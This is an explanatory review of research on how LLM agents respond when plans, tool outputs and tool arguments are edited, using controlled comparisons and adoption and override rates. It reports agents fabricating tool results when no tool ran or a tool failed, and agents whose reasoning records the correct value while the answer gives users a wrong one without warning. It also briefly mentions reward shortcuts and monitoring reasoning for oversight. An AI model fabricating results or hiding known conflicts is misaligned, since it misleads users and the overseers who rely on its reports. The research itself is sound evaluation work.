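An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading what they return and choosing its next call. Many systems divide this work between a planner, which writes a list of steps, and an executor, which carries them out, though one model often does both jobs. The plan is the message that passes from the planner to the executor.

Usually nothing forces the executor to follow the plan. The plan is text in its prompt, next to the task and a growing record of tool results, so the executor can work out what to do directly from the task. This makes plans hard to test, because a good plan mostly lists steps that a competent executor would take anyway, such as opening the faulty file before fixing a bug.

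### Two plans that differ in one place

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) dealt with this by choosing moments when an agent has two useful things to look up and could start with either. In one customer-service task, a shopper wants to change the address and items on one order (A) and cancel another (B). The two plans are identical except that one puts A first and the other puts B first.

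Another pair of plans concerns hotels in Paris. One opens with "The investigation of ratings for the listed Paris hotels comes first," while the other has "prices" in place of "ratings". The rest of both plans names the hotels, sets a price limit and asks for a calendar reminder. In a third condition, the researchers deleted the plan and left only the task and an instruction to continue.

Each run ended at the first relevant read, but not at preparatory steps such as looking up the customer's profile. The researchers sorted every run into one of eight outcomes. The agent read A, B, both at once or something else, or the run stopped because of a tool error, a reply without a tool call, an attempt to change a record, or the limit of ten responses. The denominator includes runs with any of these outcomes.

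Of the 160 tasks, 96 retail and 28 airline tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and the other 36 came from AgentDojo, which covers travel, Slack, office work and banking. On each task, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini ran each plan twice and the no-plan condition once for each of two wordings, for a total of 3,200 short runs.

### Splitting the effect in two

Let $p_A(z)$ be the share of runs that read A first in condition $z$. The conditions are $P_A$ (the plan that puts A first), $P_B$ (the plan that puts B first) and $\varnothing$ (no plan). The effect of switching the priority is

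$$D_A = p_A(P_A) - p_A(P_B)$$

and the effect of having the A plan instead of no plan is

$$R_A = p_A(P_A) - p_A(\varnothing)$$

Adding and subtracting $p_A(\varnothing)$ in the first equation gives

$$D_A = [p_A(P_A) - p_A(\varnothing)] + [p_A(\varnothing) - p_A(P_B)] = R_A + G_A$$

The remaining term, $G_A$, is how far the B plan draws the executor away from A, compared with no plan.

On the retail tasks, Luna read A first in 90.89% of runs with the A plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B plan. In percentage points:

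- $R_A = 90.89 - 84.90 = 5.99$
- $G_A = 84.90 - 0.26 = 84.64$
- $D_A = 5.99 + 84.64 = 90.63$

Switching the priority redirected almost every run, but deleting the A plan produced a change of only 6 points. The A plan could raise the rate by at most 15.10 points, because Luna already read A by default. A tester who only deleted the A plan might therefore wrongly conclude that Luna barely uses its plans, a risk that Li and colleagues call the default trap.

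The result also depends on which plan the tester deletes. Luna read B first in 94.01% of runs with the B plan and 2.60% without a plan, so deleting the B plan gives $R_B = 91.41$. If every run read either A or B, the two removal effects would add up to the switching effect. Their sum is slightly larger here because some runs read neither, and these were less common with the B plan (5.73%) than with no plan (12.50%). Subtracting the 6.77-point difference from 5.99 + 91.41 gives the switching effect of 90.63.

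| Tasks and model | Switching, $D_A$ | A plan vs none, $R_A$ | B plan vs none, $R_B$ | Identical runs that disagreed (A plan / B plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 90.63 | 5.99 | 91.41 | 4.69% / 5.73% |
| Retail, mini | 76.82 | 5.73 | 76.30 | 13.02% / 13.54% |
| Airline, Luna | 99.11 | 9.82 | 100.00 | 1.79% / 0.00% |
| Airline, mini | 92.86 | 24.11 | 91.96 | 8.93% / 14.29% |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 67.36 | 18.75 | 48.61 | 4.17% / 5.56% |
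| AgentDojo, mini | 68.75 | 20.83 | 57.64 | 5.56% / 18.06% |

There were some exceptions to these averages. In the hotel task above, Luna asked for prices first in all five runs, including the two where the plan put ratings first.

### Deleting a message and replacing it

Deleting a plan shows whether it made a choice more likely than it would have been anyway, which helps someone decide whether a planner is worth using. Replacing the plan shows whether a different one would have led to a different choice, which matters to someone who wants to correct the plan. In Luna's retail runs with the A plan, deleting the plan barely affected the choice, but replacing it with the B plan had a large effect. Since the executor followed the B plan, the small effect of deletion does not mean that it bypassed its plans.

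Besides removing the priority, deleting the plan shortens the prompt and removes any advice about preparation. In a separate set of 3,240 runs, Li and colleagues tested a neutral plan that kept the surrounding text but contained no priority. With GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, the neutral plan raised the share of runs in which the agent read A first by 26.7 percentage points compared with no plan.

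In the same experiment, the priority sentence without the rest of the plan produced switching effects of 86.7 to 100 points on the retail and airline tasks. The full plan's effect was sometimes a little larger and sometimes smaller. The executor also received the plans as a developer message, the channel that applications use to give a model its instructions. So the experiments show that these models follow a clear instruction about what to look up first, but not that they use a plan's several steps.

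### Reversing a list changes the default

Because the default may hide a plan's influence, the researchers tested where it comes from. For 20 retail and 20 airline tasks, they made A the first record and B the last in the customer's list of orders or reservations. They showed the list in its original order or reversed, without changing the records or the plans. Three models (the original two and Gemini 3.8 Flash) did 2,160 runs.

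Without a plan, reversing the list lowered the share of runs that read A first by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points. Luna's share on the retail tasks fell from 96.7% to zero. Apparently the models mostly started at the top of the list. The switching effect barely depended on the order. It was 100 points in both orders for five of the six combinations of model and task type, and 96.7 points in both orders for the sixth.

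The removal effects therefore swapped. For Luna on the retail tasks, reversing the list raised $R_A$ from 3.3 to 100 points and lowered $R_B$ from 100 to zero. A tester who used only deletion could have reported that the A plan had no effect or that it fully determined the outcome, depending on how the database sorted its records.

### How much changes without any edit

Running the same plan twice shows how often the outcome changes by chance. Paired retail runs disagreed about 5% of the time for Luna and about 13% for GPT-5.4 mini, so the models differ in consistency as well as in how strongly they respond to a switch. If a tester edits a plan for GPT-5.4 mini and its choice changes on a single task, that is weak evidence that the edit caused the change, since about one in eight pairs of unedited runs would also differ.

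Chance affects a flip rate more than it affects the averages in the table, because random changes towards A and away from A partly cancel in an average. So Mini's $R_A$ of 5.73 points could be a real effect even though it is smaller than the 13% disagreement.

For longer runs, the control has to start at the same point as the edit. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to find which step caused an agent's failure. The researchers restore the environment to the moment before a step, substitute a different action and let the agent continue. Because the agent would sometimes have succeeded on a second try anyway, they also replay its original action from the same point and let it continue afresh. They then subtract the success rate of this placebo from the success rate with the substituted action.

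### From the first read to the finished task

Li and colleagues also let 1,080 runs continue to the end of the task. Compared with runs without a plan, the success rate changed by −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points. Both extremes come from AgentDojo, where each figure comes from 12 tasks run three times, so they represent seven fewer and three more successes out of 36 runs. On retail and airline tasks, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 points, and every 95% interval included or touched zero.

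On the airline tasks, for example, switching the priority changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's first read every time, but its success rate was 30.8% with no plan, 30.8% with the A plan and 33.3% with the B plan. The small differences in success rate aren't very surprising, because the researchers chose tasks in which both reads were useful and either could come first. The intervals are also too wide to rule out effects that would matter in practice. The model used about 50% more tokens with a plan than without one.

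Plans can do more when they contain information that the executor lacks. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) used retail tasks from the same benchmark to compare a handwritten plan for each task with the same number of shuffled words from the store's policy. Like the shuffled captions in *GEASS*, the shuffled words control for length. The real plans raised success by 7.17 points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36), while the shuffled words did about as well as no plan. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones, although that split was exploratory. Nobody recorded how much whoever wrote the plans knew about the solutions, so some of the gain may come from hints that a real planner couldn't have given.

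### Removing and adding whole phases

Plans for coding agents usually set out a whole procedure. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, which uses a language model to fix reported bugs in real software. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers tested the agent with phases removed, added or reordered, with no plan at all, and with the plan repeated every five steps.

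To score compliance, they labelled each action with its phase and combined three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Coverage:** the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- **Order:** the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Fidelity:** the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. Extra phases lower it.

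The overall compliance score is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. In one run, the agent went straight from navigating to patching and then submitted its work. Coverage and order are both 0.5 and fidelity is 1, so compliance is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} = 0.63$.

Compliance measures agreement between plan and behaviour, as $F_{ID}$ did for rubrics, so it can be high even when the plan didn't cause the behaviour. With no plan at all, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order, and GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction. Their compliance with the standard plan therefore partly reflects their default behaviour. The reordered plan, which put patching before reproduction, gave clearer evidence of whether the agents followed the plan. Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug first, and its order score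 dropped to between 0.71 and 0.75. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching as the new plan required, but it also tended to do that without a plan.

When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan, seemingly because the omission acted as guidance. Their success also fell notably, whereas deleting the whole plan had reduced it only slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can be worse than none. A tester who deletes part of a message is therefore replacing it with a different one, and the receiver may respond to what the new message implies.

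The largest losses are poor evidence for that conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly without the reproduction phase, but on 349 of the 497 bugs it wrote tool calls in the wrong format. It made the same mistake on 413 bugs when the only change was an extra final phase for summarising the work. The altered prompts evidently disrupted the model whether or not the plan was complete.

Results also varied a lot by chance. Over three runs with the same standard plan, the share of bugs fixed in some runs but not others ranged from 19% for GPT-5 mini to 42% for DeepSeek-R1. In the first comparison, the four models together fixed 96 bugs only when they had no plan. Of these, 31 had consistent results under the standard plan. The researchers report that their main findings also hold for the consistent bugs.

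They advise against treating compliance with the plan as a goal. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs, where the report already contained enough information, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its compliance was slightly higher in failed runs, though not significantly. Still, repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, which suggests that a plan can lose influence as a run gets longer.

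### Changing who writes the plan

Another way to vary a plan is to change the planner. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, kept one executor, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and gave it plans from different models. The executor fixed 42.8% of bugs with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan, 49.2% with a plan from a much larger Qwen model and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of planner and executor pairs, similarly found that a weak planner lowered performance more than a weak executor did.

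The executor must have used something in Sonnet's plans to gain 15 points. Thangarajah and colleagues credit the gain solely to the quality of the plan, but the planner could also explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing it, so the plan may have told the executor where the bug was. Sonnet's plans gave a smaller gain, 9.6 points, over plans the executor wrote itself after its own planning phase. Neither comparison shows which part of a plan mattered, or whether changing one step would change the corresponding action.

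### Longer plans and partial compliance

The runs in *The Default Trap* end at a single early choice between two harmless options. The executor gives up nothing by following a priority at that point, and the runs don't show whether it would have followed the fifth step. Only 36 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks offered such a choice, including 2 of the 16 banking tasks.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, checked whether agents completed every step of their own plans in order, allowing extra actions in between. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 did so for 39% of plans with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, and 10% with eight to ten. Most of this decline could occur even if the agent were equally reliable at every step. With an 81% chance of completing each step properly, the figures would be about 39%, 25% and 15%.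 On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Gemma-4-26B dropped from 49.6% for plans with four or five steps to 4.8% for those with six or seven, where a constant chance per step would predict about 36%. The longer plans there must have differed in some other way, perhaps by belonging to harder tasks.

Under this all-or-nothing score, a run that missed one step of ten gets the same result as a run that ignored the plan. The compliance score gives partial credit but doesn't show whether the agent used the plan or would have taken the same steps without it. A tester could address both problems by switching a priority halfway through a long plan and scoring the agent's choice at that point.

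A plan may also have the most influence on the first action. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed the same actions with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and compared the model's internal states just before each action. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first action after the plan and the second, but in Qwen3 it grew over time. Mehta and Datta warn that removing the exchange also changes the length of the history, and that the replayed text after the first action can repeat parts of the plan. The plan might therefore still shape later choices through the agent's own notes.

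### Plans that conflict with the goal

Putting ratings before prices doesn't conflict with booking a hotel. The closest tests of a real conflict come from robot control, where some models write a short description of the scene and the next move before acting. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed the object names in the instruction, in this written reasoning, or in both. They tested a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as turning on a stove, all set in the same scene.

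When the instruction was correct but the reasoning named the wrong object, success fell by 20.8 points. When the instruction named the wrong object, restoring the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points, a little over half of the loss, but success was still 38.0 points below normal. These figures are changes in success, not follow rates. Many of the substituted objects weren't in the scene, so the robot often couldn't have done what the altered text implied.

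Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the same robot model, DeepThinkVLA, in *When Reasoning Helps Action* and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They steered its reasoning, which raised the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate hardly changed. A driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, did respond to corrections. In one case, its reasoning was to continue through a junction because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning to stop for the yellow left-turn arrow, the car slowed down.

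The two results for DeepThinkVLA are compatible if the model uses its reasoning to choose the target object but the camera to judge its grip. A model that usually follows one kind of detail in a plan may follow other kinds in the same plan less often.

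## Corrupting what search tools, sub-agents and code executors return

An agent works from what its tools return, as well as any plan it has. Tools may return search results, a report from another model or the output of a program. Each of these is a message, so a tester can insert a false detail and check whether it appears in the final answer.

These tests build on earlier work on question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer with another name throughout the passage. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. Their models rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and the concern was that models ignored what they read. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024)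 found the opposite problem in newer models. They changed facts in documents by varying amounts, from slightly wrong to absurd, and compared each answer with the one the model gave without the document. When GPT-4o's original answer was right and the document was wrong, the model followed the document 60.8% of the time. Models followed documents less often when the error was larger or when they had been more confident in their original answer.

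### Three tools and their false returns

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) extended this to 14 models that choose their own tool calls. For each tool, they made a plausible edit to what it returned and at least one other kind of edit.

| Tool | Task | Plausible edit | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A real value that was once right or is easily confused with the right one | The answer to an unrelated question, or an invented name or absurd number |
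| Sub-agent | Summarise three documents | One main claim replaced with a false one | A false claim added to the true ones |
| Code executor | 300 arithmetic problems | Output wrong by a factor of up to 2 | Output wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 |

For search, another model rewrote every relevant result so that the false value fitted the surrounding text. For the question "Who is the chancellor of Germany?", the plausible false value is Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, and the unrelated one is "11".

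The sub-agent is a second language model that sends back a five-sentence summary of a document the main agent can't read. In one plausible edit, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer describes the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention. The added-claim edit differs in more than plausibility. It adds a false claim but keeps the true ones, so the agent may leave out the false one simply for lack of space.

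For the code executor, the researchers replaced every number $o$ that a program printed with

$$o' = s \times o \times r \quad \text{or} \quad o' = s \times o \div r, \qquad r = 1 + p/100$$

where $s$ is 1 or −1, and $p$ is between 1 and 100 for the plausible edit. If the correct output is 200 and $p$ is 50, the program prints 300, 133.3, −300 or −133.3. Half of the "plausible" edits therefore reverse the sign, which is often an obvious mistake. A power of a positive number, for example, can't be negative.

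The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content appears in the final answer, out of those in which a tool returned it to the agent. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. The averages over the 14 models were:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption, plausible edit | Override, plausible edit | Adoption, other edits |
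|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger error) |

Agents adopted invented search answers about three times as often as unrelated ones. They seem to check mainly whether an answer is the right kind of thing, such as a person rather than "11" when the question asks for a chancellor.

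Agents adopted 35.5% of the plausible code errors overall, but 56.3% of those that kept the sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. Even when the sign was kept, they adopted 20.5% of wrong sums and 64.4% of wrong products, so they evidently reject some results that are easy to check. Models also differed greatly. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the plausible code errors and GPT-OSS-120B adopted 58.0%, although both solved around nine in ten of the problems without the tool.

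### What the no-tool baseline adds

The adoption rate is a follow rate, and a high one isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that looks up yesterday's football score should report what the search returns. If that score is wrong, the tool has failed, and the agent couldn't have known. Some adopted answers may not come from the tool, because many of the plausible values are outdated facts. A model with old training data might have answered "Olaf Scholz" without searching.

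The override rate excludes both kinds of cases by keeping only items that the model gets right by itself. If ignorance explained most of the adoption, the override rate would be much lower than the adoption rate. It is about 12 points lower for search and only 2 points lower for code. The override rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change, so allowing for changes since training doesn't explain the adoption either. For example, all 14 models correctly answer by themselves that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the edited results.

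A model that answers correctly without the tool may still be guessing. Fifteen of the documents in the sub-agent test are papers published after every model's training data ends, and the override rate on these was 49.4%. The models can't have known the findings, but some titles nearly give them away, such as "Zonated mechanosensing by PIEZO1 controls liver regeneration". Guessing is a bigger problem in a follow-up test on QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about long texts, where accuracy without the sub-agent was only 40.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The override rate there was 91.9%, but it is reasonable for a model to give up a guess about a story when a sub-agent that has read the story reports a different answer.

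The search test also gave agents little chance to discover the error. The researchers edited the results of follow-up searches too, so an agent that searched again found more support for the false answer. *SSCBench* (2026) argues that a fault-injection test should establish whether the agent could get evidence against the fault and whether it did.

In the code test, six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the user's message stated them. The prompt may partly explain this gap, because it told agents to use the tool to solve the problem, so an agent that reported its own answer would arguably have disobeyed. For search and sub-agents, whether the content came from a tool or the user made little difference. Yang and colleagues caution that the tool and user conditions also differ in whether the agent has a tool and in how the interaction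 is structured, so presentation may not explain the whole difference.

Planted errors probably have more effect than ordinary ones, because they are chosen to affect the answer and many ordinary tool errors don't. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) recorded a vision-language agent's preferred answer just before and after each call to tools such as text readers and object detectors. When the agent had been right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent's answer became wrong in 13.9% of cases (43 of 309). That figure is rough, because two automated checks disagreed on 35% of the tool outputs. When the researchers instead planted a report that a clearly visible object had not been detected, the model's probability that the object was visible fell from 0.99 to 0.14. A prompt telling the model to distrust such contradictions raised it only to 0.46.

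### Newer models and longer tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger models on 90 of the questions.

| Model | Questions on which it received a false result | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are lower than the earlier average of 56.4%, but the samples are too small to rank the models. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The number of false answers depends on the first column as well as the adoption rate. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate but gave the false answer on 32 of the 90 questions, compared with 44 for Grok 4.6, because it received false results less often.

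The problem persists when a question takes several steps. On MuSiQue, where an agent has to combine several facts, three models had an average override rate of 47.3%. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers, seven models averaged 21.4%.

In the most demanding test, six models had to look up a fact about literature using search or a sub-agent, find the matching number in a table, and use it in a calculation run by the code executor. When the tools returned correct results, the models solved more than 98% of these tasks. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 19.8% with search and 26.2% with a sub-agent. Override rates were between 48% and 66% for each tool, so agents often abandoned correct answers at both steps.

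### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents often made more tool calls after a corrupted return than after a correct one, especially with the code executor. Some models similarly kept zooming after false image crops. The extra calls may mean the agents suspected a problem, but only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content from search or code included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer-30B, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

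Yang and colleagues had another model look directly for doubts in the final reasoning of runs where the agent adopted a plausible error. The clearest evidence comes from two Qwen models whose full reasoning is available. The table covers the runs with the code executor in which these two models adopted such an error.

| Model | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning states the correct value | Final answer warns the user |
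|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

In most of these runs, the agent had written down the right number but still gave the user the wrong one. It may have stated the right number without endorsing it, and the "conflict" label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting, so these figures don't show how often the agent believed the tool was wrong. They do show that the false answers weren't simply due to an inability to do the arithmetic. With wrong captions, Zhao and colleagues sometimes saw the reverse, where the reasoning accepted the false claim but the answer was right.

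The pattern may not hold for other models. For GPT and Gemini, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning. The correct value appeared in the GPT summaries for less than 1% of adopting code runs, which could mean that the models didn't notice it or that the summaries omitted it. For Gemini, only eight of the 289 adopting code runs had a readable summary.

### Attempts to reduce adoption

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models: weigh what the tool returns against what the agent already knows ("Compare"), run a different follow-up check when the two conflict ("Verify"), and tell the user about conflicting evidence ("Disclose"). Each cell gives the percentage-point change in how often the agent adopts plausible errors, then the change in its accuracy when the tool is correct.

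| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 / −3.3 | −9.8 / −4.5 | −9.0 / +0.2 |
| Verify | −4.0 / −0.1 | −4.0 / +1.8 | −9.8 / +0.1 |
| Disclose | −2.9 / −0.9 | −1.0 / −1.8 | −1.6 / +0.1 |

The table compares the same items with and without the instruction because an instruction can also change when an agent searches. With "Compare", GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%, mostly because it received false results on additional questions and resisted them. On questions where it received a false result both with and without the instruction, adoption fell by only 3.1 points. The same instruction lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results from 90.7% to 71.5%, probably because it searched less often.

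"Verify" is the best of the three, since it lowers adoption without reducing accuracy. Its effect on search may be larger than measured here, because the follow-up searches returned the same false answer. The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the code executor, "Verify" lowered adoption by 29.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano and made no difference for Gemma-4-31B.

Reliability labels, which the researchers tested only on search, had a similarly small effect. When they marked results as having low reliability and told agents to consider the labels, adoption fell by 4.0 points, the same as with "Verify". Agents still adopted the false answer about 70% of the time. Marking results as highly reliable or naming Reuters or Reddit as the source made little difference. When agents weren't told to consider the labels, none of them had a clear effect on average.

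Training models to resist false results also helped little. The researchers trained three open models on examples of search with correct and corrupted results. The best method was DPO, with responses that resisted the false result as the preferred ones. Somov and colleagues used DPO for the opposite purpose, to make models follow edited messages. Adoption fell by 4.7 points for Qwen3-30B, and by 1.4 and 1.1 points for the other two models, which could be chance. Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate successful runs with correct results raised its adoption by 12.1 points and lowered its accuracy with correct results by 11.0 points. The experiments were small, with only 327 pairs of responses for DPO, so larger ones might do better.

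The final approach was activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. A simple classifier could use that activity to distinguish correct from corrupted code executor results almost perfectly, even in runs where the model accepted the number. The researchers calculated the average difference in activity between correct and corrupted results, then added a multiple of it to the model's activity on 100 new problems. A small amount lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with corrupted results from 23% to 29%. A larger amount lowered adoption to 3%, but the model then solved only 10% of problems even when the tool was correct.

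Steering Gemma-4-31B by the small amount lowered adoption from 28% to 25% and accuracy with corrupted returns from 17% to 7%. Steering it the opposite way at twice the strength raised that accuracy to 36% and left adoption almost unchanged. The difference between the two internal states therefore doesn't simply control how suspicious the model is. The adoption rate is a poor measure of success by itself, since an agent can reject a false number and give another wrong one.

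### Changing the request instead of the return

A return can also be wrong because the tool received the wrong request. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) intercepted an agent's first tool call and changed one argument to another valid value, such as a different city, patient or date. If the agent asked for the weather in London, the tool might look up Manchester instead, and the agent would carry on with that result. The tools were simulators that always returned the same result for the same stateless request, so Gurram could work out what the agent should have seen.

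Seven models attempted the same tasks with and without the change, making 1,085 pairs of runs. Gurram scored every run in three ways. The main one was a program called the validator, which checked which tools the agent called, the arguments the tools received, any resulting changes such as a new appointment, and whether the values in the answer matched what the tools should have returned. The others were a majority vote of three language models and a simple search for matching text.

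| Scoring method | Error rate, original argument | Error rate, wrong argument | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| Three language models | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| Matching text | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

(The first change differs slightly because of rounding.)

The two weaker methods failed because the benchmark's reference answers only describe the tasks, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The text search accepts any answer containing the right words, even if the temperature is wrong. The language models were stricter and marked most answers wrong in both conditions, so they detected few changes from right to wrong. Gurram used the simulator's output to check 18 disagreements between the validator and three human annotators, who had seen the same uninformative references. The validator was right in 16 cases, and the other two were ambiguous.

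The effect was larger, at 44.7 points, in the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without errors. Whether a pair falls in this group depends on what happened after the change, so the figure describes those runs and isn't a clean causal estimate. The validator also counts a run as wrong unless the agent repeats the call with the correct argument, even if the agent noticed the problem and declined to answer. Of the 286 runs that went from right to wrong, 39 ended in a refusal. In another 157, the agent never repeated the call correctly, and in 135 of those it also reported values that the correct return doesn't support. Most of the effect is therefore a real loss of accuracy, but it isn't an adoption rate.

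### Results from tools that never ran

Two of the seven models seemed almost unaffected by the wrong argument. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose by only 0.6 points, but it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. It wrote a tool call and a final answer together, with made-up results in the answer. With unaltered arguments, its accuracy was 63.4% when measured by the text search and 5.6% when measured by the validator.

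Across 13 models, Gurram found such fabricated results in between 0% of runs (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) and 42.5% (Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B). The detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

The software running the agents caused much of the problem. It accepted a final answer written in the same output as a tool call and ended the run before the tool could respond. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no tool ran. With a standard function-calling interface, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 93.5% of runs instead of 61%. Stopping the model's output after each tool call would presumably prevent most of these fabrications. The models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Testers should check that the agent received the edited message before concluding that the agent resisted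 it.

Agents also invent results after a tool has run and failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested eight kinds of failure in 16 subject areas and found that fabrication depended most on whether the tool signalled the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that the most harmful failures return plausible but incomplete data, which agents rarely question. Even DeepSeek, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of runs where a tool had only partly succeeded.

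### Never produced, never seen, or seen and misused

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the run may not have produced the right evidence, the evidence may not have reached the agent, or the agent may have received it and failed to use it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) separated these cases using PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator. The agents set up a simulation, ran it and answered a multiple-choice question about the result. Because the simulator is deterministic, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check what each one had produced.

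For numerical questions, they measured three rates:

- **Build ($p$):** how often the agent's simulations produced the correct value.
- **Exposure ($s$):** how often the agent saw that value, given that a simulation produced it.
- **Closure ($c$):** how often the agent answered correctly, given that it saw the value.

The product $psc$ is the share of questions that the agent answered correctly with the evidence in view. Total accuracy also includes lucky guesses.

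The researchers either put the simulator's report directly into the agent's context or saved it as a file and gave the agent a table of contents. The second method saves space, and many agent systems now handle long outputs similarly.

| Model and delivery | Build | Exposure | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, report in context | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
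| GPT-5.1, report in context | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

For GPT-5.2, $psc$ fell from 59.8% to 46.7%. The simulations were about as good as before, and most of the loss came at the last stage. When given only a table of contents, GPT-5.2 never opened the report in 60.3% of runs. Instead, it usually read a second file that it had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits.

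The extra digits caused mistakes. In one run by GPT-5.1, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was one of the options, but the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750 and chose that. When truncating a value would lead to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once in 35.

To confirm that delivery was responsible, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions and continued from the same point with each kind of delivery. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in context and 61.8% with the table of contents. This resembles an interface edit, except that it changes how the message is delivered, not its content.

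Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source and to copy its value exactly as printed raised closure to about 99% for both models. That instruction both identifies the right file and gives the agents a reason to avoid the other one.

The second file would also complicate a corruption test. A tester who changed the pH only in the report would see no effect in runs where GPT-5.2 never opened it, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the simulator, when its answer still depended on the simulation through the other file. The tester should change the value in both files and record which one the agent opened.

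## Following a message versus resisting a wrong or injected one

Suppose a fact-checking pipeline correctly answers "yes" to a question about a claim, and a tester changes the answer to "no". If the verdict stays the same, Somov and colleagues call the receiver unfaithful. If the false "no" comes from a search tool and the final answer changes, Yang and colleagues call the receiver overreliant. The experiments are nearly identical, since both replace a true message with a false one and rerun the receiver.

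The argument for following messages is that it makes a model easier to control and oversee. A teacher most needs to correct a rubric when the model is confident and wrong, and a model that accepts only the corrections it agrees with can't be corrected then. People who read messages to catch misbehaviour also need the information that determines the output to pass through those messages. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training that routes more of this information through a model's written reasoning. On tasks that included code repair with exploitable rewards, the training made the model's shortcuts easier to see. A receiver that silently repairs bad messages may give good answers, but anyone who reads its logs will get the wrong idea of how it reached them.

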